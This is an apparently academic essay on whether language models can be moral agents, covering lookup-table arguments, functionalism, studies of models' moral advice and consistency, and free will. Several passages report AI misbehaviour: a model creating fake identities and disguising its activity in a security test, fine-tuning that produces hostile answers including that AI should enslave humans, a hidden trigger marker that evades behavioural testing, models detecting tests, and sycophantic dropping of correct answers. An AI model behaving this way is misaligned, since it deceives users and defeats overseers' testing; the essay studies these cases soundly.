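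A model's answer to a famous moral dilemma is weak evidence of anything beyond memory, since the training text probably contains many such answers. A good answer to a dilemma nobody has described before is much better evidence of some internal organisation, though it doesn't show which kind.

### Whether the table might think after all

McDermott goes further and doubts that the table would have to be mindless. Suppose a program modelled Aunt Bertha's mind so well that it thought as she does. Compilers often speed up a program by writing out a repeated step several times instead of looping back to it. Because the test lasts only an hour, a compiler could in theory write out the whole program as a list of instructions for every possible conversation, and that list is the table. Each change the compiler makes preserves the behaviour, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which the intelligence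 would disappear.

The lack of a sharp boundary is not decisive, since there is also no exact moment when day becomes night. A more serious difficulty is that the compiler has to work out what Aunt Bertha would say before it can fill in a row. That seems to require running the model of her mind on that conversation, so any thinking happened before the judge arrived. McDermott himself excludes a table written by actors because the judge would only be receiving the actors' thoughts after a delay. The same reasoning seems to apply to a table filled in by a thinking program.

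### From behaviourism to biology

In June 2022, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told *The Washington Post* that he believed the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. He said he knew a person when he talked to one, whether the person had a brain of meat or a billion lines of code. Two days later, Block wrote on Twitter that every system people are sure is sentient processes information mainly by converting electrical signals into chemical ones and back, and that it would be foolish to assume this doesn't matter. Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* puts the two men at opposite ends of a range of views, with two kinds of functionalism between them.

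| View | What a mind requires | A table that controls a robot just as a human brain would | A language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviourism | Dispositions to behave in the right ways | Has a mind | Has mental states to the extent that it has those dispositions |
| Input-output functionalism | A natural or artificial brain whose outputs depend on its inputs in the right way | Has a mind | May have some mental states, whatever its internal wiring |
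| Mainstream functionalism | The right organisation between input and output as well | Has no mind | Depends on what happens inside |
| Organicism | Biological processes like those of a brain | Has no mind | Has no mind while it runs on ordinary chips |

Behaviourism has difficulty crediting a completely paralysed person with beliefs, because she has lost the disposition to move. Input-output functionalism can still do so, because the signals her brain would send depend on what it receives in the same way as before.

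Pelczar defends a version of input-output functionalism about thinking, and accepts that the table-driven robot would think. He argues that natural selection favoured brains because of how they made animals behave, and that different wiring with the same outputs would have served equally well. Since brains evolved to think, he concludes that thinking is the relation between inputs and outputs. This does not clearly follow. Evolution favoured a taste for sweet things because it led animals to calories, but liking sweetness is not the same as obtaining calories. Pelczar acknowledges that his opponents can similarly say that thinking is partly a matter of *how* a brain produces behaviour.

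He then challenges them to explain why the wiring matters. If they object that the table is wasteful, he answers that warm-blooded animals use more energy than cold-blooded ones and still regulate their temperature, so a table might think inefficiently. If they object that it doesn't reason, he answers that reasoning requires one belief to depend on others, and that the table's later states also depend on its earlier ones. The first answer is convincing, but the second is less so, because a train's arrival at one station depends on its having passed the previous one, and we wouldn't call that an inference. Pelczar agrees that not every dependence counts as reasoning, but thinks both sorts of functionalist can adopt any good account of which ones do.

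Pelczar's view does not imply that present language models have minds like ours. Their inputs and outputs are mostly text, whereas a brain also registers sights and pains and controls muscles. He thinks that people cannot yet judge whether these models are thinking agents, but should take the possibility seriously. Mainstream functionalists would want to know what computations produce the text. They do not object to silicon as such, and would accept that an artificial brain had a mind if it shared a human brain's organisation in enough detail.

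Under organicism, as Pelczar describes it, even that is not enough. But biology can have a more limited role. In *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, McLaughlin and Rose suggest that material could matter to feeling in a way it does not matter to intelligence. A silicon machine might then be intelligent and feel nothing, like the robot Semler asks her readers to build. McLaughlin and Rose also imagine scientists who assemble a sperm and an egg from basic molecules and grow a baby called Art. Art would be an artefact, but with a normal upbringing he would become a moral agent. A biological requirement therefore need not exclude everything people make.

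### Conduct, reasons and blame

Suppose a language model and an impossibly large lookup table both refuse to help a burglar and explain that the lock belongs to his neighbour. The neighbour is equally safe in both cases. Anyone judging only the conduct can ignore the inner workings, except as a guide to what a system will do in situations nobody has tested.

The inner workings matter much more to whether the system refused *because* the lock was the neighbour's. The table gives a different output when the reasons differ, since it has another row for a man locked out of his own house. But reasons-responsiveness also requires recognising the reasons, and on Block's account the table doesn't do that. The neighbour's ownership mattered to whoever wrote the row, and if the table arose by accident, it mattered to nobody. An input-output functionalist would reject this distinction between recognising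 reasons and producing the right outputs, so the two sides disagree about who or what had the reason.

McLaughlin and Rose hold that if two beings have the same mental abilities, either both are moral agents or neither is, and that a robot with the right abilities could be held accountable. On that principle, a difference in inner workings excuses a system only if it changes those abilities. Inner workings also affect which people are to blame. If a lookup table of prewritten replies tells a burglar how to open a lock, somebody wrote that reply for that conversation and can be asked why. Nobody wrote a language model's reply, so its makers have to answer for how they trained and tested it. Schmitz and Bryson care whether a penalty can reliably influence whatever receives it, and on that basis the table and the model are equally unsuitable for punishment, however differently they work.

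### What would settle the question

To judge moral agency by inner workings, people would need to agree on which inner organisation it requires and have a way to detect it. McLaughlin and Rose write that the necessary mental abilities are "not a settled matter". They suggest that a moral agent needs thoughts about thoughts, such as a belief about what someone else wants, and the mental sophistication of people past a certain age.

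Nye and Yoldas offer a more detailed candidate in *Artificial Moral Patients*, although they ask which systems can be harmed, not which can do wrong. They require representations and goals that combine flexibly across many tasks. Roughly, an inner state represents that something is true if it combines with the system's various goals to produce behaviour that would achieve those goals if that thing were true. A state representing the lock as the neighbour's would help produce a refusal when the goal was to prevent theft, and advice to knock next door when the goal was to return a lost key. The h in the toy model fails this test because it only ever pushes towards refusal. In 2021, Nye and Yoldas thought it extremely unlikely that any existing system qualified, because such systems had narrow ranges of tasks. That reason no longer applies to language models, which can discuss locks, chess and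 tax in one conversation.

As with a global workspace, researchers could look for this by altering one internal pattern. In a lookup table, changing the row about the neighbour's lock would leave every other reply unchanged. In a system with a real representation of ownership, changing that representation should alter the refusal, the advice about the key and the answer to a question about who may sell the house. Researchers have begun to make such changes inside language models. Their results could persuade a mainstream functionalist that a model has the relevant organisation, but an organicist already knows that the chips contain no neurotransmitters and would need an argument that their absence doesn't matter.

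## What tests show about the moral behaviour of current language models

The duck-typing argument depends on the factual premise that some language models behave as moral agents do. Most of the evidence for this premise concerns what models write when someone describes a moral problem to them. There is much less evidence about what they do during long tasks that behaving well would make harder to complete. An ethics lecturer can give sound moral advice and still falsify his expenses, and the premise could likewise be true of a model's advice but false of its conduct.

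### Blind comparisons of moral advice

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran versions of both tests that Allen, Varner and Zinser had proposed. They showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or was not wrong. The acts ranged from robbing a passer-by at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. One passage in each pair came from OpenAI's GPT-4 and the other from an undergraduate. The researchers used GPT-4's first answers but chose the best student answers from 68 respondents.

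The participants first compared the passages without being told that a machine had written some of them, and only seven guessed. They rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, fair and virtuous than the students', but no more compassionate. The preference was consistent but not overwhelming, with participants agreeing with GPT-4 in about two more of the ten pairs, on average, than with the student. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test. The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to identify it. About 80 per cent of them were right more than half the time, so GPT-4 failed the test of being indistinguishable from a person.

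Nearly everyone knows that armed robbery is wrong, so the participants were mostly comparing the quality of the explanations. GPT-4's were also longer, averaging 405 characters against 324. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to style.

Later studies used harder cases from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' dilemmas. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, 900 people rated advice on 50 of these dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the raters judged GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. In Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged caution about such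 findings because the column's questions are so difficult.

GPT-4o might have seen some of Appiah's answers in training, and the raters were not experts. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, addressed both problems. They used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper had published after GPT-4's release, and gave the model one of Appiah's replies to imitate so that the styles would match. Their 187 recruits included business students and an expert panel of academics and clergy. The raters found the two sources about equally useful, but when they had to choose, they picked GPT-4's advice 57 per cent of the time. The experts picked it 55.5 per cent of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out an even split. In a second experiment, 642 people chose Appiah's advice 53 per cent of the time when the labels were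 visible and 46 per cent when they were hidden. People who judge a system by its behaviour may therefore also be influenced by how it is labelled.

People can also prefer a model's advice without agreeing with its moral judgements. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o and an older model predicted how 940 people would rate 60 situations. The predictions rose and fell with the human ratings but clearly differed from them in 52 of the situations. The models rated good actions higher than people did and bad actions lower. Someone could use such a model to find out which of two acts is worse, but its answer about how severely to judge an act would often differ from most people's.

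All of these studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, although two of them appeared in 2026. Newer models probably write better advice. The studies show that a model can write a single reply to a moral question that readers like at least as much as a thoughtful person's. Giving advice is part of what a moral agent does, since people go to wise friends for it, but the studies do not show that a model would follow its own advice.

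### Values in ordinary conversations

Anthropic studied how its model behaves when nobody has set it a moral problem. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues analysed 700,000 anonymised conversations between users and Claude from one week in February 2025. About 308,000 of them involved opinion or judgement. Another copy of Claude read these and identified 3,307 different values expressed in the replies. Most were practical, such as helpfulness, professionalism and transparency.

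The values Claude expressed varied sensibly with the subject. It mentioned healthy boundaries unusually often when giving relationship advice, for example, and historical accuracy when discussing controversial events. In 28 per cent of the conversations, Claude strongly supported the values the user expressed. In about 7 per cent it acknowledged them but offered another perspective, and in 3 per cent it strongly resisted them, mostly when users asked for unethical content. In a few conversations Claude expressed values such as dominance and amorality, probably because users had found ways around its training.

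This is better evidence for the premise than a questionnaire, because the users had real questions and the model was not answering a test. But it covers only what the model says, and the company that sells the model gathered it and used the same model to classify it. A reply that praises honesty would count as expressing honesty even if the next paragraph contained an invented reference. The difference between what a model says and what it does matters more now that developers give models tools. Someone who had read only Mythos 5's opinions about deception would probably not have expected it to create fake identities and then disguise its activity, as it did in the security test.

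### Changing the wording

Ideally, a moral agent's judgement changes when the facts change, but not when the question is merely reworded. Early models often changed their answers when only the wording changed. In 2023, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reported that ChatGPT argued both for and against sacrificing one person to save five, depending on how the researchers worded the dilemma. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' judgements. They concluded that earlier claims about which moral views models hold were untenable, because the tests had partly measured reactions to the layout.

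*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with people. The models were more altruistic than a representative American sample in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. But they were more inclined to recommend doing nothing when both acting and not acting would cause harm. Unlike people, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no". Such a model might advise a nurse against reporting a colleague if she asks "Should I report him?" but against keeping quiet if she asks "Should I keep quiet?" The researchers traced these biases to the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, since versions without that training showed them much less.

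*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test on newer models. The researchers queried GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick between January and April 2026 to find out whether a model's choices fit any ranking of moral wrongs at all. A model that judges cruelty worse than disloyalty and disloyalty worse than unfairness should also judge cruelty worse than unfairness, a property called transitivity. If a model's choices run in a circle, it cannot be choosing by how bad it judges each wrong to be.

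The researchers used one-sentence descriptions of seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, disloyalty, unfairness and disrespect for authority. They paired each kind with every other, making 21 pairs, then asked each model which act in a pair was worse and recorded the probability it gave to the answers "1" and "2". They repeated this at six levels of severity and with the acts in both orders, which produced 60 complete sets of choices across five models.

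In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more probable answers all fitted a single ranking. Random answers would do so in only about one set in 416, because only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible patterns of 21 choices form a ranking. Only 8 sets met a stricter standard, which also required the model to give each choice a probability of at least 90 per cent. GPT-5.2 did best, fitting a ranking in 10 of its 12 sets and meeting the stricter standard in 6.

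The order of presentation had a large effect. When the researchers swapped the two acts in every pair, the pattern of choices changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm fell from the worst kind of wrong to the second least bad. This order effect also weakens the evidence from the 36 successful sets. If a model always chose the first act it read, and the researchers listed the seven kinds in a fixed order, its choices would form a perfect ranking without reflecting any view about wrongness, and swapping the acts would reverse that ranking. No model was that extreme, but even a partial tendency to choose by position would make choices look more principled than they were.

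Averaging can hide such problems. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices across all the conditions, four of the five models appeared to rank wrongs in much the same sensible order, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. Yet for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings in their separate sets. Invented figures for three wrongs show how averaging can produce a ranking that none of the sets contain.

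| Probability of judging | First order | Swapped order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty worse than disloyalty | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Disloyalty worse than unfairness | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Cruelty worse than unfairness | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the first order, the model ranks cruelty above disloyalty, disloyalty above unfairness, and unfairness above cruelty, so its preferences form a circle. Swapping the order reverses the circle. The averages rank cruelty first, disloyalty second and unfairness third, although the model's choices never followed that ranking.

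People's moral judgements also shift with the order of the options, and Wasson and colleagues say it is unsettled whether the effect is larger in models. They had to exclude Claude, because its probabilities are not available, and they switched off the models' ability to reason before answering. A model that reasons first might correct for the order, as a careful person would. The results therefore count against the premise for quick judgements by models of early 2026, but do not settle whether it holds when models reason first, as many people now use them.

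Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue more broadly in *Position* that this kind of variation keeps systems built on language models from being normal agents, because an observer cannot reliably identify a single agent that stays the same over time and acts consistently. They cite the model's random sampling, its sensitivity to wording and its lack of memory between calls. Supplying the earlier conversation helps, but they point out that whoever edits the conversation then determines what the agent remembers. If someone deletes the message in which a model promised to keep an address private, the promise no longer affects the model's behaviour.

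Perrier and Bennett argue from how these systems work and report no experiment showing how often real ones become unstable. Human memory can also fail, and a person with amnesia can still be kind. But a moral agent is ordinarily someone whose promises others can rely on, and an assistant whose commitments depend on how software trims a transcript is unreliable in a way that few adults are. Perrier and Bennett recommend measuring stability before, during and after a system's release, which would let developers test their objection.

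### Good answers and the reasons for them

A model could pass every test so far without responding to anything morally important. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of the morally relevant considerations. They argue that existing tests mainly measure performance.

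The roadmap identifies three obstacles to measuring competence. The first is what it calls the "facsimile problem" (*Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, 2026), in which a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments underneath. Joshua May, one of the article's co-authors, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, that testers need questions the models have never seen, since models may have memorised answers to famous dilemmas. One example in the article involves artificial insemination and a family in which a father is also a half-brother. Someone new to the case has to work out whether the odd relationship harms anybody.

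Another obstacle is that moral questions involve many details, only some of which are relevant. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues want testers to vary both kinds of detail. A competent model should change its answer when a surprise party is involved, but not when only the day changes. The remaining obstacle is that moral standards differ between cultures and professions, so a model that serves many kinds of user may need to work within several sets of standards. May does not think current systems are morally competent, though he expects future ones might be.

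In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compared six models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. They marked each answer on whether it identified the relevant features of a case, gave them suitable weight, and recognised when more information was needed. On the short, tidy cases that most tests use, the models generally did better than the ordinary people. The researchers then wrote new cases in which the relevant features were mixed with irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than people.

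The reversal is important because tidy cases identify the moral issue for whoever answers them. A test question that says "your friend asks you to lie to her husband" names the lie, but in life the lie might be one line in a long chain of messages about a holiday. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar make a related complaint in *Beyond Verdicts*. They argue that existing tests mostly check whether models match human judgements and reveal little about the reasoning that advisers and autonomous agents will need.

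*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) offers newer and more favourable evidence. It argues that some poor results came from how researchers posed the question, since a model writing an essay about a case may leave out points it would have made if prompted. When the researchers instead asked leading models to list everything a good analysis of a case should cover, the lists included 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in lists that people had written. This suggests that recent models can find most of what matters when asked to look for it, but not that they would notice the same things while doing another task, such as booking a holiday.

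*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that passing one test does not establish a capacity and failing one does not rule it out. A model may fail a test of understanding false beliefs because it cannot answer in the required format, even though it gives the correct continuation a higher probability than the wrong one. People who want to deny that models have some capacity can also set a standard that many humans would fail. Many adults would not fully meet the definition of competence that Haas and colleagues use, since they sometimes judge a stranger by his accent or make different decisions before lunch than after it.

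The importance of competence depends on what the duck-typing argument is used to decide. For Brophy's question of whether a system is fit to deploy, competence matters only as a guide to future performance. But people treat one another as moral agents partly because they take one another to have reasons. A facsimile of moral reasoning would therefore not be enough to justify treating a system as a moral agent, because a sufficiently varied test would show that it does not behave as moral agents do.

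### Narrow training and broad changes in conduct

The tests described so far used unaltered models, but other researchers have changed a model's weights slightly and looked at what else changed. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which someone asks for programming help and receives code with a security flaw, without any warning about it. Nothing in the examples concerned ethics or politics. The researchers then asked the retrained model ordinary open questions, such as what it wished for or what a bored person might do.

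On eight selected questions of this kind, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others recommended dangerous activities. The researchers trained another copy on similarly flawed code, but with requests in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That copy did not become hostile. The code was equally unsafe in both sets, so the difference seems to have come from what supplying it implied about the assistant, which was deceiving the user only in the first set.

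The toy refusal model shows why training on one kind of request can affect others. Suppose a trainer carelessly labels a request with a harm cue and no reassurance as "comply". The model refuses such requests with probability 0.88, so the error is −0.88. With a step size of 1, the weight on the harm cue, h, falls from 3 to 2.12 and the constant falls from −1 to −1.88.

| Request | Refusal before | Refusal after |
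|---|---|---|
| Harm cue, no reassurance (the example used) | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Harm cue, reassuring context | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| No harm cue, no reassurance | 0.27 | 0.13 |

The model has become more compliant with requests that the trainer never showed it, because its responses to them depend on the same weights. But this toy example does not explain why training on insecure code would lead a model to talk of enslaving humanity. For that, the weights would need to contain something that flawed code and hostile opinions share, perhaps a general tendency to behave like someone who means harm.

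Later experiments found internal patterns of about this kind. A language model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, and researchers can add a fixed pattern, called a direction, to that list or remove it. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, found a direction in a small open model that they had trained on bad medical advice. Removing it greatly reduced the harmful answers, and removing the same direction also worked in copies of the model trained on different bad data. Researchers at OpenAI, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), found that a feature associated with morally questionable characters became more active in their retrained models, and that training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore normal behaviour.

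These results suggest that training produces a fairly small number of broad dispositions, each affecting conduct in many situations, rather than a separate rule for each moral situation. Researchers can find and change some of these dispositions. Their breadth helps the duck-typing argument, because moral agents also have traits that show up in different parts of their lives. People expect a man who cheats his customers to be a less reliable friend, but they don't expect a wrong tax rate in a spreadsheet to affect unrelated calculations.

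Experiments on flawed code also show how shallow a model's moral behaviour can be. A short stage of training on bad code can undo some of it, and training on good code can restore it, whereas an adult's honesty does not usually depend on the code they have recently written. In Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, a researcher who has built moral tests for models recalls that the systems were so bad before instruction tuning that even minimal moral competence seemed out of reach. Instruction tuning, a relatively short stage of training, made the difference.

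In a further experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write flawed code only when a certain marker appeared in the request. The model behaved well without the marker but gave hostile answers again when it was present. A tester who judged the model by its behaviour and did not know about the marker could have asked thousands of questions and found nothing wrong.

### A test that could decide the premise

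The premise holds best for written advice on a clearly described problem, where models have matched or beaten people in blind comparisons and recent ones can list most of the relevant considerations. It fails for quick choices between competing wrongs, at least in the early-2026 models that Wasson and colleagues tested, because most of those choices depended partly on which option came first. The evidence above is too limited to show whether the premise holds for long tasks in which models use tools and could gain by cutting corners.

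A better test would put the moral problem inside another task. Suppose a model is told to complete the sale of a house by Friday, and one of the documents is a survey that reports a leaking gas pipe. The testers record whether the model tells the buyer, then change one thing at a time. The figures below are invented and show how many times the model warned the buyer in a hundred runs.

| Version of the task | System A | System B |
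|---|---|---|
| Leak not repaired | 95 | 95 |
| Leak not repaired, documents in a different order | 94 | 60 |
| Leak repaired, with a certificate | 10 | 90 |
| Leak not repaired, and no sign that the task is a test | 93 | 40 |

An ordinary test contains only the first version, on which the two systems perform the same. The other versions show that System A responds to the danger, while System B responds to the words "gas leak", their position in the file and the presence of an examiner. The last version is hard to build because models sometimes detect that they are being tested. Testers can make the task look more like real work, or examine records of real work, as *Values in the Wild* did with conversations.

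The deadline also matters, because it stands in for the self-interest that McDermott thought an ethical decision has to overcome. It is doubtful that a language model has interests, but it can be assigned a goal that honesty would obstruct, and testers can vary how urgent that goal is. They should also give the same task to people, with a real bonus for finishing by Friday. Some estate agents would keep quiet about the pipe, and a model should not have to behave better than every human moral agent to count as behaving like one.

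If a system kept getting System A's results across many unfamiliar jobs, and people did no better, it would be hard to deny that it behaved like a moral agent in those respects. The result would apply only to the weights tested. Given the experiments on flawed code, nobody could assume that it still held after the developer had trained the model a little more, even if that training seemed unrelated to ethics.

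## Whether fixed weights rule out choice and blame

Suppose a frozen language model kept warning house buyers about leaking gas pipes, whatever the order of the documents and whether or not anyone seemed to be testing it. A critic could still refuse to praise it for the warnings, or to blame it for the few runs in which it kept quiet, because its weights determined what it would do. The philosopher Bill Vallicella gives a short version of this objection, which Malcolm Pollack's *Hard Questions About AI* (2025) reproduces. Moral responsibility presupposes free will, he argues, and robots have none because they are "mere deterministic systems". Applied to a frozen model, the argument runs as follows:

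1. The weights and the input together fix the probability of every output.
2. The model chose neither its weights nor its input.
3. If things that a system did not choose fix how likely it is to do something, the system does not choose whether to do it.
4. Nobody can fairly blame a system for what it did not choose.
5. Therefore nobody can fairly blame a frozen model.

In a long conversation, much of the input consists of the model's own earlier replies, so the claim about the input needs a small correction. But the same weights produced those replies from earlier input, so the critic can still trace everything back to the weights and the user's messages.

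### Why random sampling does not help

When a prompt has a harm cue and a reassuring context, the toy refusal model refuses if the program draws a random number below 0.73. A burglar gets no instructions if the draw is 0.40 but learns how to open the lock if it is 0.80. The model is the same in both conversations, so anyone who praised it for the refusal and blamed it for the instructions would be responding to luck. Vallicella says the same about quantum events in a robot's circuits. In his view, a free action is one that the agent causes, and a random event does not qualify.

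The draw is usually not strictly random, since a program calculates it from a seed. The model loses nothing when the draw is removed, since its consistent refusals at temperature zero look more like a settled policy than refusing 73 times in a hundred. If there is anything to blame, it is the tendency to help 27 burglars in a hundred, which comes from the weights.

### Fixed dispositions and varying acts

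The premise about choice might rule out human choice too. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. If it is true, factors nobody chose determine every human action. Compatibilists hold that people can be free even if determinism is true. In a survey that Christian List cites in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), almost 60 per cent of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists. Sceptics instead accept that nobody ever deserves blame.

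Libertarians about free will (a view unrelated to political libertarianism) reject both positions and hold that some human choices are undetermined and free. They can use the argument against machines while exempting people, but they have to explain how an undetermined choice differs from chance. Their objection also has little to do with frozen weights, because a model that kept learning by a deterministic rule would be no freer in their sense.

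John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave an influential compatibilist account in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Roughly, they hold a person responsible for an action if the process that produced it was the person's own and was responsive to reasons. To test for responsiveness, they keep the process the same and ask what it would have led to if the reasons had been different. A man washing his hands before dinner will stop if he hears his daughter fall downstairs, while a man with a severe compulsion may go on washing.

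This test keeps the process fixed, so frozen weights don't prevent a system from passing it. A fixed disposition can also produce different acts in different situations. The toy model refuses far more often when a request contains a harm cue, just as a woman whose generosity never changes may lend money to one brother and refuse another who gambles.

*Moral Agency in Silico* (Porter, 2024) applies this kind of compatibilism to language models. Porter gave models moral dilemmas at temperature zero, to exclude chance, then introduced a personal relationship or social pressure in further prompts. Porter reports that the models adjusted their choices in response to new information and to inconsistencies in their own answers, and concludes that they have a degree of free will. The hypothesis would have failed if their decisions had never changed.

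Changing decisions with the context is a very easy test to pass. The toy model does it, and nobody would credit it with free will. A change can even count against a system if it responds to pressure rather than to a reason, as when someone drops a moral objection because his friends roll their eyes. Porter also predicts that models will experience psychological discomfort when they notice a contradiction, but a corrected answer is no evidence of discomfort.

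The toy model's responsiveness is too limited in another way. If a user says that a child is trapped in a fire behind the neighbour's locked door, the model still refuses with probability 0.88, because it detects the lock but cannot detect the fire. Fischer and Ravizza require a responsible agent to recognise reasons in a pattern that makes sense to other people, and some of those reasons must be moral. A full-sized language model would probably help with the door, which is at least the beginning of such a pattern.

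### List's three conditions for free will

Fischer and Ravizza do not require that a responsible person could have done otherwise. List does, so he has more to prove when he argues that an AI system could have free will. He sets three conditions:

1. Intentional agency: the system pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: there are different courses of action it could take.
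3. Causal control: those beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

A judge relies on something like these conditions to distinguish a planned killing from one a sleepwalker commits. She doesn't ask whether the defendant could break the laws of nature, or whether he controlled everything that formed his character. List thinks the same standards should apply to machines.

List tests whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether people have good explanatory reasons to view it as meeting them. He differs slightly from Dennett in treating a successful explanation as evidence that the agency is real, not as what agency consists in. As with Dennett's stance, the toy model fails and a full-sized language model may pass. An investigator who asks why a self-driving car drove through a junction rather than stopping is comparing two options, and List argues that such explanations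 presuppose that the car had both.

His account of causal control works in the same way. List's intention to vote "yes" in a committee causes him to raise his arm because he would not have done so without the intention, and would have done so with it in other similar circumstances. The exact state of his neurons explains the vote less well, because many slightly different states would have led to it. Likewise, a model's representation of a lock as the neighbour's could explain its refusal better than the billions of multiplications that carry it out.

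It is harder to see how a deterministic program could have alternatives. In earlier work List answered that what is possible depends on the level of description. At the level of the chips, the seed and the input allow only one reply. But an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals does not mention the seed, and at that level both refusing and helping remain possible. A critic will object that these alternatives only reflect ignorance of the seed, and that a roulette wheel has open possibilities in the same sense. List can reply that a roulette wheel is not an agent and so fails his other conditions. That answers the roulette comparison, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks a real alternative must be open at every level.

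The reliability of a well-trained model is a much weaker objection. Martin Luther supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when asked to renounce his criticism of the Church. List thinks Luther could have renounced it but was not prepared to abandon his values. Alejandro Rosas makes a related point in *The holy will of ethical machines* (2012) about machines that feel no temptation to do wrong. Kant thought a divine will would follow the moral law without struggle, and did not consider it unfree for that reason. A model that always refused to help burglars would therefore not be unfree merely because it was predictable.

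List does not claim that any existing system has free will. The Finnish philosopher Frank Martela does, according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*. He examined two agents powered by language models and concluded that generative AI meets all three conditions. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats List's conditions as necessary but not sufficient. It reserves "strong" free will for systems that can revise their ultimate goals in light of their values, and holds that this requires phenomenal consciousness and the emotions involved in holding one another responsible, such as resentment. The requirement for emotions returns to the dispute between Véliz and Semler. The requirement to revise goals bears more directly on frozen weights, although few adults often revise their ultimate goals either.

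### Taking a moral reason as a reason

A system can respond to the facts that matter morally without caring that they matter. In her thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler describes a man who avoids telling a sexist joke only because the women in the room would stop talking to him. His reason for not telling it is not a moral one. Semler thinks that all of ChatGPT's reasons are of this kind. It refuses to produce racist stereotypes because human raters ranked such outputs low. She grants that children also learn from praise and scolding, but says that they later become able to reflect critically on moral principles. She doubts that training on human rankings gives a model the same ability.

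The comparison with the man does not quite fit a frozen model. He expects something from the women this evening, whereas the model gains nothing by refusing, because its training is over. The rankings explain how it got its weights, just as natural selection explains why parents love their children. But parents do not love their children in order to spread their genes, so we cannot tell from the history of a disposition what reason, if any, an agent acts on now. A model trained on rankings might have acquired a concern about racism, a general tendency to write what raters like, or something else.

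These possibilities lead to different behaviour when approval and morality conflict. The man would tell his joke in a room full of men who enjoyed such jokes. A model that only seeks approval should likewise produce the stereotype for a user who makes clear that he would enjoy it. Semler cites a 2023 experiment in which language models answered difficult questions correctly, then abandoned their answers when users raised invalid objections. This suggests that those models agreed too readily, although it is weak evidence about newer ones.

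### Conforming to a norm and being committed to it

In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) proposes a way to test whether a system is committed to a norm and not just obeying it. A committed system keeps trying to follow the norm when this becomes difficult, and does better when it gets the chance. People can be committed to a norm and still break it, as a careful driver does when she misses a speed sign. In Fleig-Goldstein's view, an agent that breaks a norm it is committed to is a candidate for blame, whereas a system that breaks one without any commitment is merely incompetent.

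Fleig-Goldstein argues that a system is committed to a goal if and only if it has what he calls a meta-reflective capacity towards it, which is the capacity to keep doing as well as its limits allow when those limits change, by changing its approach if necessary. One vegan eats meat when a restaurant offers nothing else, another only when starving on a desert island, and a third would rather die. All three are committed, to different degrees. Fleig-Goldstein counts one commitment as stronger than another only if everything that defeats the first would also defeat the second, but not the reverse. He therefore does not rank someone who gives in only to hunger against someone who gives in only to embarrassment.

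The toy model shows conformity without commitment. Suppose an engineer changes the model so that c counts the reassuring messages in a conversation, and a burglar keeps repeating that he is a locksmith.

| Reassuring messages | Score | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.12 |

The burglar gives no new evidence after his first message, but the model becomes more and more willing to help him. A person who cared about the neighbour would ask for proof, and would probably be more suspicious by the fourth message.

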